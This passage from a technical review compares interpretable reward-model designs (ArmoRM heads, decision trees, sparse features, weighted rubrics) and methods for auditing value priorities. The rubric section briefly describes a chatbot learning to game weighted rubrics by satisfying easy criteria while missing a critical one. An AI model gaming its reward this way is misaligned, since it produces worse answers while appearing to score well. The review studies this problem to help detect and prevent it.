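The descriptions on the right are easier to turn into tests. If a head favours boxed final answers, a researcher could test whether a chatbot earns a higher reward by boxing a wrong answer. Some descriptions also point to possible faults. One head on preference-700K apparently favours "Generic, textbook-style exposition rather than direct answers to the prompt", and another favours broad, tangential exposition. An auditor would want to know about these heads, even though other heads may outweigh them.

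However, most of the contribution-based descriptions for preference-700K mention only a property of the response, not when the head applies. On Reddit, one head favours cooking answers that link to authoritative sources, while another favours "Concise, opinionated tips rather than recipe links or lengthy lists". The difference could reflect different groups of voters or different kinds of question. A list of the prompts with the largest weights would help to tell which, so the two kinds of description work better together.

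### How the researchers scored the signals

The researchers compared the signals on each head's top-ranked test pairs, averaging the results over cutoffs from the top 1% to the top 10%. On Reddit, these cutoffs give between 15 and 150 pairs per head.

- Agreement is the share of these pairs on which the head alone prefers the same response as the full model.
- Expert accuracy is the share on which the head alone prefers the response that people chose. The head's advantage is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the other heads on the same pairs.
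- The removal flip rate is the share on which removing the head changes the full model's verdict.

In the penguin example, the head scores the correction 0.30 higher than the invented answer. Suppose the other heads together score the invented answer 0.10 higher. The full model then scores the correction 0.20 higher, so its ranking matches the head's, and removing the head reverses that ranking. If the other heads instead score the correction 0.10 higher, the full model's margin is 0.40. Removing the head then leaves the ranking unchanged, even though the head supplied three quarters of the margin.

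Fidelity again tests the written description, this time on new pairs of responses. A smaller version of GPT-5 picks the response that fits the description better, or neither if the description doesn't distinguish between them. Fidelity is the rank correlation between these judgments and the head's signal.

### The controlled comparison

The cleanest test applies all three signals to one trained model, using the Reddit data:

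| Signal | Agreement | Expert accuracy | Advantage over other heads | Removal flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 77.9% | 64.2% | 1.2 points | 8.3% |
| Score difference | 85.6% | 64.9% | 6.6 points | 7.5% |
| Contribution contrast | 93.4% | 78.9% | 6.2 points | 7.9% |

Wang, Mu and colleagues conclude that contribution contrast is the most effective signal. It scores clearly higher than the others on agreement and expert accuracy, but part of that lead comes from how each method selects its pairs.

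A head's contribution is part of the total, so the larger it is, the more likely the total is to have the same sign. Suppose the other heads' combined contribution in the three examples above were random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.15. The head would agree with the full model 98% of the time on pairs like the penguin question, compared with 79% for the poem and 73% for the trick question. Contribution contrast would therefore rank first on agreement even if the heads were unrelated.

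Expert accuracy has a similar problem. Subtracting a head's advantage from its accuracy gives the average accuracy of the other heads on the same pairs. This is 72.7% on the pairs with the largest contribution contrasts and 58.3% on those with the largest score differences. Selecting pairs by contribution contrast instead of score difference therefore raises both the head's own accuracy and the other heads' accuracy by 14 points, because the selected pairs are easier.

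Contribution contrast and score difference are about equal on the advantage and the removal flip rate. The comparison also includes no fidelity figures, so we can't tell from it which signal would produce the most accurate descriptions of this model. The arithmetic of the weighted sum supports contribution contrast better than these results do.

 

### Training matters more than the signal

The researchers trained the model in that comparison with the three penalties from the June study, but applied them to the contribution contrasts. This gives contribution contrast a home advantage. They also trained one model with the penalties aimed at the weights and another with them aimed at the score differences, and two of the paper's tables together show how contribution contrast does on each:

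| Target of the penalties | Signal | Agreement | Expert accuracy | Removal flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Weight | 57.6% | 51.2% | 1.3% |
| Weights | Contribution contrast | 64.5% | 59.9% | 0.2% |
| Score differences | Score difference | 62.2% | 58.1% | 2.6% |
| Score differences | Contribution contrast | 61.7% | 58.2% | 0.1% |
| Contribution contrasts | Contribution contrast | 93.4% | 78.9% | 7.9% |

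Contribution contrast does no better than score difference on the model with penalties on score differences, where removing a head also changes fewer verdicts. On the model with penalties on weights, it improves agreement by 7 points over score difference. Changing the training raises contribution contrast's agreement by about 30 points, so applying it to an existing reward model is unlikely to produce figures like those in the last row.

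The comparison between complete methods changes both the signal and the training at once. In this comparison, the June method penalizes the weights and chooses examples by weight, while the August method uses contribution contrast for both.

| Data | Method | Model accuracy | Fidelity | Agreement | Expert accuracy | Removal flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| preference-700K | June | 83.8% | 0.37 | 87.1% | 77.4% | 0.6% |
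| preference-700K | August | 83.6% | 0.41 | 87.6% | 82.2% | 1.5% |
| Reddit | June | 72.4% | 0.34 | 57.6% | 51.2% | 1.3% |
| Reddit | August | 70.7% | 0.37 | 93.4% | 78.9% | 7.9% |
| Reddit, Skywork backbone | June | 71.2% | 0.21 | 69.7% | 59.8% | 9.7% |
| Reddit, Skywork backbone | August | 71.8% | 0.34 | 94.2% | 77.7% | 7.9% |

The large gains are on Reddit, where the June method works badly with 20 heads. On preference-700K the two methods are close, and the heads' average advantage over the other heads is 3.0 points with the August method and 6.3 with the June method. With a 4-billion-parameter Skywork model as the backbone, the Reddit results are similar, except that the June method has the higher removal flip rate. The study also includes two baselines built on sparse autoencoders, which split a hidden state into many separate features. One had the highest removal flip rate on both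 datasets, but its agreement and accuracy were far below the August method's.

The researchers also repeated the June study's human ratings, this time on the Reddit data. The August method got the highest ratings on both questions, which supports the claim that its descriptions make sense to people. But the sample was as small as before, and it came from the dataset where the June method was weakest.

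### Why removing a head seldom changes the verdict

The removal flip rates are low even though the test uses each head's own top pairs. Removing a head changes the verdict on about one in 65 of these pairs on preference-700K and about one in 13 on Reddit.

A head can contribute a lot and still have a low flip rate. Removing it flips the verdict only if the other heads together score the opposite response higher, by a margin smaller than the removed head's contribution. This seldom happens on easy pairs. On preference-700K, a head is right on 82% of its top pairs and the other heads are right on 79% of the same pairs, so the verdict would usually be the same without it.

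The August penalties allow this kind of redundancy. The diversity penalty applies to the sizes of the heads' contributions, so two heads with identical scores can avoid it if the weighting network uses them on different prompts. If a researcher removes one head, the other can provide the same score.

High agreement can be misleading, as an ablation without any penalties shows. On the Reddit data, the heads in this ablation agree with the full model on 99.8% of their top pairs. Their expert accuracy is 95.2%, although the full model is right on only 70.9% of all pairs. But the heads' average advantage over one another is 0.1 points, and removing one flips 0.02% of verdicts. The heads are nearly identical, so each one agrees with the total, and ranking pairs by a head's contribution selects those that are easiest for all the heads.

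The flip rate also depends heavily on the settings:

| Number of heads (Reddit) | Removal flip rate, June method | Removal flip rate, August method |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.7% | 6.6% |
| 10 | 11.1% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 7.9% |
| 30 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The main experiments use 20 heads, the number at which the August method does best. With five or ten heads, the June method finds far more pairs on which a head decided the outcome. The results also depend on the penalty coefficients. Doubling the one that concentrates the contributions, from 0.5 to 1, cuts the August method's flip rate from 7.9% to 0.03% and its agreement to 62%, probably because a few heads dominate. Setting it to zero gives a flip rate of 7.0% and doubles the heads' advantage to 12.6 points, but lowers agreement somewhat. That version may well be better for an auditor who wants heads with distinct roles.

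Redundancy has caused similar trouble in research on language models. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether four common statistics, including how often a model uses an expert and its average weight, predict the harm from removing it. They removed the highest- and lowest-ranked active experts at 200 positions in a text, for each of five layers in three models. None of the statistics reliably predicted which removal would do more harm. In one model, removing seven of the eight active experts from any of the early and middle layers tested had little average effect on its predictions, but removing them from the last layer had a larger effect. Reward heads have no later layers to compensate for a missing head, so the result doesn't apply to them directly, but it shows why a researcher needs to test removal rather than infer its effect from a weight.

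### How much the descriptions capture

The August method's fidelity ranges from 0.34 to 0.41. At 0.41, the judge's answers account for about 17% of the variation in the ranking of a head's contributions, so the description misses most of what the head does. One reason is that the description is based on only ten of the 4,000 validation pairs, and those are the most extreme ones. The improvement over the June method is also hard to interpret, because the June fidelity measures how well descriptions predict weights, while the August fidelity measures how well they predict contributions.

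General quality could account for some of the correlation. A head that usually favours the better response will tend to match a description like "Specific, concrete answers rather than vague generalities", and so will most other heads. The judge is instructed to ignore general quality unless the description mentions it, but many descriptions nearly do. A simple check would be to swap descriptions between heads. If a description predicted another head's contributions as well as it predicted those of its own head, it wouldn't be describing anything specific to either.

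Three of the 20 heads on preference-700K have the same description, "Exact adherence to output-format constraints", and five more have descriptions that mention step-by-step answers. The researchers measured this overlap as the average similarity in meaning between descriptions, where identical descriptions score 1. On preference-700K, the average was 0.58 for the June method and 0.59 for the August method, so there was no improvement. On Reddit, it fell from 0.77 to 0.59.

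The sample answers in GPT-5's instructions may have contributed to the repetition. One was "follows exact output-format constraints". Another was "science-fiction questions answered with detailed in-universe reasoning", and a Reddit head's description reads "Science-fiction and comic-book lore questions answered with specific in-universe explanations". These descriptions could still be accurate, since preference-700K contains many format requests and the Reddit data includes a science fiction forum. Rerunning the procedure with unrelated sample answers would show how much the samples influenced the wording.

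Wang, Mu and colleagues write that their method can't guarantee that heads correspond to clean or meaningful preferences, and that it may miss patterns that are rare or absent in the training data. For instance, if no pair in the data differs in flattery, a head that strongly favours flattery will have no large contribution to reveal it. They also describe their metrics as indirect, because nobody knows the true structure of the preferences, and say that a head's description may be incomplete and that other descriptions may also fit.

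No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison, and the same group developed both the August method and its main baseline. The nearest outside support comes from language models. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) made a model process neutral prompts with the experts it normally uses for religious words. Religious words became about 3.5 times as likely as normal when those experts had a weight of 0.42, but the effect disappeared at 0.125. Random experts didn't produce it at any weight. They conclude that the choice of expert sets the direction of the effect and the weight sets its size, which is also how a contribution contrast works.

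ArmoRM would be a useful starting point for another group because its heads already have labels. Researchers could compare each head's contribution-based description with the quality that annotators rated.

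## Reward models with simpler weighting rules

A developer who finds prompt-dependent weights too hard to explain can choose a simpler rule, such as the same weights for every prompt, a short decision tree, or a list of criteria in plain English. This would probably reduce accuracy somewhat. For example, the penalties that made latent heads easier to recognise lowered accuracy by one to three points.

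### One set of weights for every prompt

To test fixed weights, Wang, Xiong and colleagues kept ArmoRM's 19 heads and length correction but replaced its weighting network with 19 numbers learned in the same setup. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench and includes the single-score model that supplied ArmoRM's backbone. The older test sets in the last column count half as much as the other categories.

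| | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Older sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 |
| 19 heads, fixed weights | 84.9 | 99.4 | 62.3 | 90.2 | 92.5 | 75.3 |
| 19 heads, prompt-dependent weights | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |

The weighting network adds 4.1 points overall, with 3.2 coming from Chat Hard and 1.1 from Reasoning, while accuracy on Chat falls slightly. These gains don't quite match the original argument for prompt-dependent weights, which was largely about risky prompts. Fixed weights already reach 90.2 on Safety, and the network adds only 2 points there. On Chat Hard, fixed weights do slightly worse than the single score, so the 19 heads help there only when their weights can change.

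This is a fair test of the weighting network, because the heads are the same in both models. But Wang, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that it covers only one 8-billion-parameter model and one English benchmark. The test also doesn't show whether the network picks out the qualities that matter on hard prompts or just learns the labelling rules of its training datasets.

One compromise would be to fit separate fixed weights for a few kinds of prompt, such as coding, maths and casual chat. If five sets of weights recovered most of the 4.1 points, an auditor could read them all in a few minutes.

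### Decision trees over rated qualities

In a January 2025 blog post, Li replaced the weighted sum with a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests. Li took two Skywork reward models and trained five linear heads on each to predict the HelpSteer2 ratings. To compare two responses, the model predicts all five ratings for both and subtracts one set from the other. The tree then tests these differences one at a time. It might first test whether the first response is more helpful by at least 0.03 and then whether it is more correct. Each path ends in a probability that people prefer the first response, which is the share of training pairs on that path where they did.

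The training procedure chooses each test to make the outcome as predictable as possible. If the first response wins half of all pairs, the average log loss starts at 0.69. A helpfulness test that splits the pairs into two equal groups, where the first response wins 80% and 20% of the time, would lower the loss to 0.50. A coherence test that gives 60% and 40% would lower it only to 0.67, so the procedure would test helpfulness first. Li stopped at three levels, so the tree has at most seven tests.

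Li also fitted trees that predict the choices of people and various language models from human ratings of the responses. The trees for people and GPT-4o both test helpfulness first, then correctness, then coherence. The tree for Llama-3.1-8B tests verbosity first, which suggests that this model relies on length much more than people do. The order of the tests is easy to overinterpret, because helpfulness and correctness largely overlap in this data and a tree that started with correctness might predict almost as well.

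Trees can also produce circular preferences. Suppose the more helpful response wins if the gap is over 0.03, and otherwise the more correct one wins:

| | Helpfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Response B | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Response C | 0.54 | 0.70 |

If response A is preferred to B and B to C for correctness, but C is preferred to A for helpfulness, no single score per response can represent all three preferences. Training a chatbot usually requires such a score. The problem doesn't arise on RewardBench, which only compares pairs.

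Li's larger model scored 95.4 on RewardBench and the smaller one 94.5, compared with 90.8 for ArmoRM. All three averages cover the same four categories and leave out the older test sets. Most of the performance of Li's models comes from their backbones, because the original Skywork models already scored 94.3 and 93.1. The new heads and the tree together added 1.1 and 1.4 points. Li doesn't compare the tree with a weighted sum of the same five ratings, so it's unknown how much of that gain comes from the tree.

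The scores show that a very short rule needn't lose accuracy. But the rule may be short because the heads, as in ArmoRM, use a hidden state from a backbone that already models overall preference. If the helpfulness head mostly reproduces that preference, reading the tree's rule doesn't explain how the score it uses was produced.

Trees are more informative when their inputs have an obvious meaning. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, trained tree-shaped reward functions for simple control tasks and video games. In one task, an agent had to balance a pole on a cart and keep the cart within a certain range. The learned tree rewarded small pole angles but had no clear test for the cart's position, because the pole usually fell long before the cart went out of range in the training data. An agent trained on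 this reward still did well from the usual starting position, so its behaviour there wouldn't have revealed the fault. Unlike pole angle, which is a physical measurement, helpfulness in Li's tree is a neural network's estimate.

### Many small features with fixed weights

Another approach replaces broad qualities like helpfulness with much narrower features. A sparse autoencoder produces these features by converting a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from which it can approximately reconstruct the hidden state. Each position in the list is a feature, and ideally its value is nonzero only for texts that share some recognisable property.

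Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM on such features. Their main version keeps the first half of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and passes its hidden state through an autoencoder with 65,536 features, at most 192 of which are active for any response. If $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, the reward is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, z_i(x,y)$$

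The weights $w_i$ are the same for every prompt. Training with the Bradley–Terry loss sets them without any ratings. GPT-4o then describes each feature based on texts that activate it.

| GPT-4o's description | Weight (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +8.0 |
| Ethical considerations | +7.1 |
| Derogatory and offensive | −8.3 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −8.8 |

The weights have sensible signs, but some of the feature descriptions are doubtful. One of the example texts for "ethical considerations" is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask", so this feature may partly reward polite endings. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how consistent each feature's texts were, but they report examples rather than an average. *SparseRM* (2025) also builds a reward model on sparse features, and only four of its ten most prominent features for a truthfulness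 dataset were directly connected to judging whether statements are correct.

Fixed weights also don't stop the prompt from affecting how a response is scored. SARM computes its features from the prompt and response together, so a feature could be active for refusals of dangerous requests and inactive for refusals of harmless ones. The feature itself would then depend on the prompt, and an auditor could miss this if the feature's description was just "refusals".

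On RewardBench 2, the main version of SARM scored 73.6, compared with 66.5 for ArmoRM. SARM was trained on preference pairs that Skywork had published, so a fairer comparison is with a Skywork model nearly twice its size, which scored 71.8. Versions of SARM built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama scored only 62.5 and 64.2. The choice of backbone therefore had a large effect on the score, while the readable weights did not obviously lower it.

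Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant. Scores for good responses to safety prompts rose, and other scores hardly changed. This is close to the kind of repair ArmoRM's developers wanted to make possible. However, the test measured scores, not whether the model then ranked responses better.

### What fixed weights can miss

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use a much smaller autoencoder to find out what preference datasets reward. For each pair of responses, they subtract one response's text embedding, a list of numbers that captures much of its meaning, from the other's. The autoencoder turns the difference into 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A regression then estimates one coefficient per feature while controlling for length.

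Over seven datasets, the sparse features had an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for an ordinary 3-billion-parameter reward model. AUC measures accuracy and is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions, so the 32 features recover about two thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing. The features' descriptions had an average fidelity of 0.33, meaning that a description accounts for about 11% of the variation in its feature. About 20 of the 32 descriptions correlated with their features to a statistically significant degree.

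Even such rough descriptions can be useful. In votes from LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the winning answer was often unsafe. Movva and colleagues reversed 1,000 of the votes where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2's safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no loss in overall accuracy.

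Another of their findings shows the risk of a fixed weight. In a dataset called Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. This is probably because sustainability was irrelevant to most of the prompts. A reward model with a fixed negative weight on this feature would also penalise it in an answer about recycling. To avoid this, the model needs either a weight that changes with the prompt or a narrower feature, such as mentioning sustainability when nobody asked about it.

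Movva and colleagues found that including the prompt in the embeddings didn't improve their predictions. This is only weak evidence against prompt-dependent weights, because they had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems. ArmoRM's weighting network improved accuracy on Reasoning, which includes such questions.

### Principal components as heads

Principal component analysis is an older way to split up a hidden state. It finds the directions in which the data vary most, with each direction at right angles to the others. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, applied it to the differences between the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses, and used each direction as a reward head. They set the weights from a few example pairs that show what a user wants:

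$$w_k = \frac{e^{-L_k}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}}$$

Here $L_k$ is head $k$'s Bradley–Terry loss on the examples, so the weights are fixed for each user but can differ between users. A head that predicts the examples perfectly has a loss near 0, and one that scores every pair equally has a loss of 0.69. The first head therefore gets only about twice as much weight as the second.

With five examples for each of five RPR criteria and a 2-billion-parameter backbone, 100 of these heads reached 90% accuracy, compared with 71% for a single score. But 100 random directions reached 77% or 85%, depending on how the researchers drew them. Much of the gain therefore comes from having varied heads to choose from, regardless of what they measure.

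Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine the heads one by one. They report that one head was right on 96% of humour pairs, but they picked it as the best of 100 using the test data, so the figure is higher than it would be on new pairs. When Movva and colleagues replaced their autoencoder with principal components, average fidelity fell from 0.33 to 0.13, so the components are apparently hard to name.

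### Weights written in words

A rubric avoids the naming problem because a person or language model writes the criteria in words, often separately for each prompt. A second language model, the judge, decides whether a response meets each one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula for the reward:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_i(x,y)}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Criteria with negative weights describe things to avoid. Results below 0 become 0, and results above 1 become 1.

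The weights can also have definitions. The instructions for *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, define +3 as the weight for a criterion without which a response is "fundamentally flawed or incomplete", and +1 as the weight for a nice-to-have. These definitions let people argue about whether a criterion deserves +3, which is hardly possible with the 0.199 that ArmoRM gives code complexity.

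But the weighted sum doesn't enforce these definitions. Suppose a rubric has one critical criterion with a weight of +3 and four others with a weight of +1 each. A "fundamentally flawed" response that misses only the critical criterion scores 4/7, or 0.57, which is higher than the 3/7, or 0.43, for a response that meets only the critical criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* warns that a chatbot can learn to exploit this by meeting easy criteria to make up for missing a critical one.

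A criterion's written weight may also differ from its effective weight. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges that give each criterion a continuous score based on how much more probable "Yes" is than "No". They define a criterion's reward gain $\Delta_k$ as the average score of responses that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. Its effective weight is then $w_k \Delta_k$, where $w_k$ is the written weight. With one judge, the gains had a mean of 22 and a standard deviation of about 9. At equal written weights, a criterion with a gain one standard deviation above the mean has about 2.5 times as much influence as one with a gain one standard deviation below it.

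Removing this imbalance made the rankings worse. When Fan and colleagues used the correct labels to give every criterion the same gain, the share of response groups in exactly the right order fell from 75% to 70%, partly because boosting a criterion with a small gain also boosts the noise in its scores.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) also considers a method in which the judge receives all the criteria and weights at once and returns a single score. The weights are then only instructions, and no formula ensures that the judge follows them.

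### Does it matter who writes the weights?

*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the weights alone by keeping the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed on six benchmarks. Average accuracy was 73.0% with equal weights and 73.2% with weights that a language model assigned directly. The language model's weights did worse than equal weights on two of the six benchmarks.

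Their own method got nearly 76%. It has the language model decide which of two criteria is more important, for every pair of criteria, and gives the more important one a fixed multiple of the other's weight. In one of their examples, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France, while another gets the capital wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing. With equal weights on the three criteria, the wrong answer wins by 0.67 to 0.33. If correctness has three times the weight of each of the others, the right answer wins by 0.6 to 0.4. (Yang and colleagues chose two settings separately for each benchmark, which probably flatters the method a little.)

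Setting weights separately for each prompt doesn't always help. *RUBAS* (2026), which uses rubrics to train AI agents to act safely, compared weights that a judge wrote for each task with one fixed set. The fixed set did at least as well on safety for all three models, and 3 points better for one. Rubric criteria can already vary with the task, so changing the weights may matter less than in ArmoRM, where the 19 heads are always the same.

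Whether a written weight is better explained than a computed one depends on who writes it. If a hospital decides that correct doses deserve +3, the weight is a policy, and the hospital can give reasons that others can dispute. If a language model writes the weight, most of the opaque step now happens inside that model. Yang and colleagues' method produces a brief reason for each comparison and repeats the comparisons if they contradict each other too much. This check can catch inconsistency but not a bias that the model applies consistently, and a plausible reason may not be the one that led to the choice. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) derives written criteria from as few as 70 preference pairs, which similarly leaves open why those pairs led to those criteria.

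People's stated priorities may not match their behaviour either. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 people said they valued in chatbot responses with their ratings of 29,347 responses. Features the survey hadn't mentioned, such as length, formatting and refusal language, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as estimates of the seven qualities it had asked about. This is a serious problem for weights meant to predict preferences, but less so for weights that set a standard.

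### Comparing the designs

The table applies the four questions about interpretability to each design.

| Design | Which weights did the prompt receive? | Why did it receive them? | What does each part measure? | What did the weights do to the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting network (ArmoRM) | A new set for each prompt | Hard to trace | A rated quality, perhaps mixed with others | Exact contributions from 19 heads |
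| Fixed weights on the same heads | The same 19 numbers every time | They fitted the training pairs best | As above | As above |
| Decision tree | None, only up to seven tests | Each test reduced the training loss | As above, with five ratings | A path of up to three tests |
| Sparse features (SARM) | The same 65,536 numbers every time | They fitted the training pairs | A short description, often incomplete | Exact contributions from up to 192 features |
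| Principal components | One set per user | Each head's loss on a few examples | Mostly unknown | Exact contributions from 100 heads |
| Written rubric with a weighted sum | The numbers beside the criteria | The writer's judgment | A written criterion, as the judge interprets it | Exact contributions, given the judge's scores |

No published study appears to have compared all these rules on the same backbone and data, so differences between their benchmark scores are weak evidence about the rules themselves. Researchers could compare several of them with little compute by keeping ArmoRM's heads and fitting only the weighting rules (fixed weights, separate weights for a few kinds of prompt, and a small tree) to the same preference pairs.

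## Auditing how a reward model weighs values

Most reward models output a single score, so an auditor has no weights to read. But by comparing the scores of enough pairs of responses, an auditor can estimate which values tend to win when they conflict. For models with visible weights, the same method provides an independent check on conclusions drawn from the weights.

### Inferring priorities from verdicts

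In law, discretion is the room a judge has to decide when the rules conflict or don't settle a case. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measure how annotators use this kind of discretion when they pick the better of two responses. For each pair of responses, they asked GPT-4o which one better followed each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful", "reject cruelty" and "protect free speech". GPT-4o could also answer "neither".

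The principles reach a consensus if at least one favours a response and none favours the other. They conflict if they favour different responses. When two principles conflict, the annotator's choice shows which one won. The researchers counted these wins for every pair of principles, then fitted a priority $w_c$ to each principle so that

$$P(\text{annotator sides with } c \text{ over } c') = \sigma(w_c - w_{c'})$$

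This is the Bradley–Terry formula with principles in place of responses. If honesty wins 73% of its conflicts with kindness, its priority is 1 higher than kindness's. These priorities only summarise verdicts, so a principle can get a high priority because it tends to agree with something else the annotators cared about.

Buyl and colleagues applied the method to two public datasets of human preferences about safety, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Principles conflicted in only 15–20% of the pairs. In the HH-RLHF conflicts, no principle won every time, but people gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech came near the bottom, as expected in a dataset about avoiding harm.

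Annotators also went against the consensus on 29% of consensus pairs in HH-RLHF and 14% in PKU-SafeRLHF. The researchers call these choices arbitrary, which seems a little harsh because the annotators weren't working from these 21 principles and GPT-4o may have misjudged some pairs.

The researchers next treated reward models and chatbots as annotators too. They trained reward models on each dataset, then used those models to train chatbots. To compare a model's priorities with people's, they calculated the share of pairs of principles that the model ranks in the opposite order. Identical rankings would score 0%, and a random ranking would score about 50%.

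| Judge | Against consensus, HH | Against consensus, PKU | Ranking differs from people's, HH | Ranking differs from people's, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Llama reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral reward model | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama chatbot, before training | 66.1% | 48.2% | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama chatbot, after training | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
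| Mistral chatbot, before training | 8.0% | 58.7% | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral chatbot, after training | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |

The reward models learned people's priorities fairly well, but the chatbots trained on them did not. The chatbots' rankings were slightly further from people's than before this training, though all four changes are within the margin of error. So an auditor who finds that a reward model ranks honesty first can't assume that the chatbot trained on it will do the same.

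There are at least two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot, which limits how much the reward model can change the chatbot. The test may also have missed real changes. Training altered what the chatbots write, but the researchers measured their priorities by showing them two responses and asking which was better. The Llama chatbot went against the consensus on two thirds of the HH-RLHF pairs, which is worse than chance, so it may have been bad at answering this kind of question.

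Another limitation for models with prompt-dependent weights is that the method gives one ranking of principles for a whole dataset. A model that favours honesty on medical questions and kindness on questions about grief would appear to have no strong preference between the two. An auditor could rank the principles separately for each kind of prompt, but would soon run out of data, because 21 principles form 210 pairs and most comparisons contain no conflict.

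The priorities inferred from annotators' choices also depend on the question they are asked. PKU-SafeRLHF annotators gave an overall preference and said which response was more helpful and which was safer. The priorities implied by their overall choices differed from those implied by their helpfulness choices on 26% of pairs of principles, and from those implied by their safety choices on 32%.

### How the prompt and the backbone affect the score

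In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten released reward models more directly, including ArmoRM and two of Dorka's models. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. They then asked about the "best" and "worst" thing ever.

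Many tokens scored badly on both the "best" and the "worst" question, and a few, such as "depends", scored well on both. A reward model that treated "worst" as the opposite of "best" would have reversed its ranking of the answers. Nine of the ten models distinguished more sharply between positive words than between negative ones on the "best" question, and five did the opposite on the "worst" question. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking annotators only for the better response may leave reward models less sensitive to differences between bad responses.

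In ArmoRM, the wording of a prompt can affect both the heads' scores and the weights. The study analysed total scores, so it doesn't separate the two effects. An auditor with access to the weights could separate them by scoring the answers to the "worst" question with the weights from the "best" question. Any remaining difference between the two questions would come from the heads' scores.

The language model that a reward model is built on also affects how it weighs values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* tested the same ten reward models on 54 versions of the question. On positive questions, models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than models built on Gemma did, while the Gemma models ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher. On average, five of the Gemma models' ten highest-scoring tokens were about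 relationships and none were about achievement, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama models.

The ten models differ in other ways, so the researchers trained reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical preference data. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Around 100,000 pairs seemed necessary to overcome it. Two reward models from another group still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, although their training method was designed to preserve more of the original language model.

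Biases inherited from a base model are a problem for any audit based on weights. ArmoRM's backbone is a Llama model, so a bias in it could affect all 19 heads. Reading the weights wouldn't reveal the bias, and moving weight from one head to another might not remove it. However, the evidence for inherited bias comes from one-word answers, and an inherited preference for the word "freedom" may have little effect on how a model ranks two paragraphs of medical advice.

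### Does the hidden state distinguish the qualities?

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models' hidden states contain information about harmlessness and the five HelpSteer qualities. They trained linear probes on each frozen model to predict a response's ratings. The easy version of the test has two classes, such as helpful and unhelpful, and the hard version has three.

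ArmoRM's backbone comes from FsfairX, one of the models they tested, so the results show roughly what information is available to ArmoRM's heads. The table gives accuracy on the easy version.

| | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 83.2 | 66.0 | 69.8 | 68.8 | 90.8 | 79.5 |
| Llama-3 8B chatbot | 77.1 | 63.2 | 61.8 | 62.8 | 87.6 | 78.3 |
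| RM-Gemma-2B | 54.5 | 71.7 | 74.5 | 72.5 | 90.9 | 82.2 |

FsfairX beats the ordinary Llama chatbot on all six qualities, which suggests that training on preferences made the hidden state more informative, but the last row is a reason for caution. Five of the 16 models have exactly 90.9% on complexity, and RM-Gemma-2B has 71.7% on helpfulness in both the easy and the hard version. Their classifiers most likely give every response the most common label. If so, FsfairX does no better than a constant answer on any quality except harmlessness. The hidden state could still contain information about the other five qualities, because accuracy is a poor measure when one label is so common. The correlation between predictions and ratings would be more informative.

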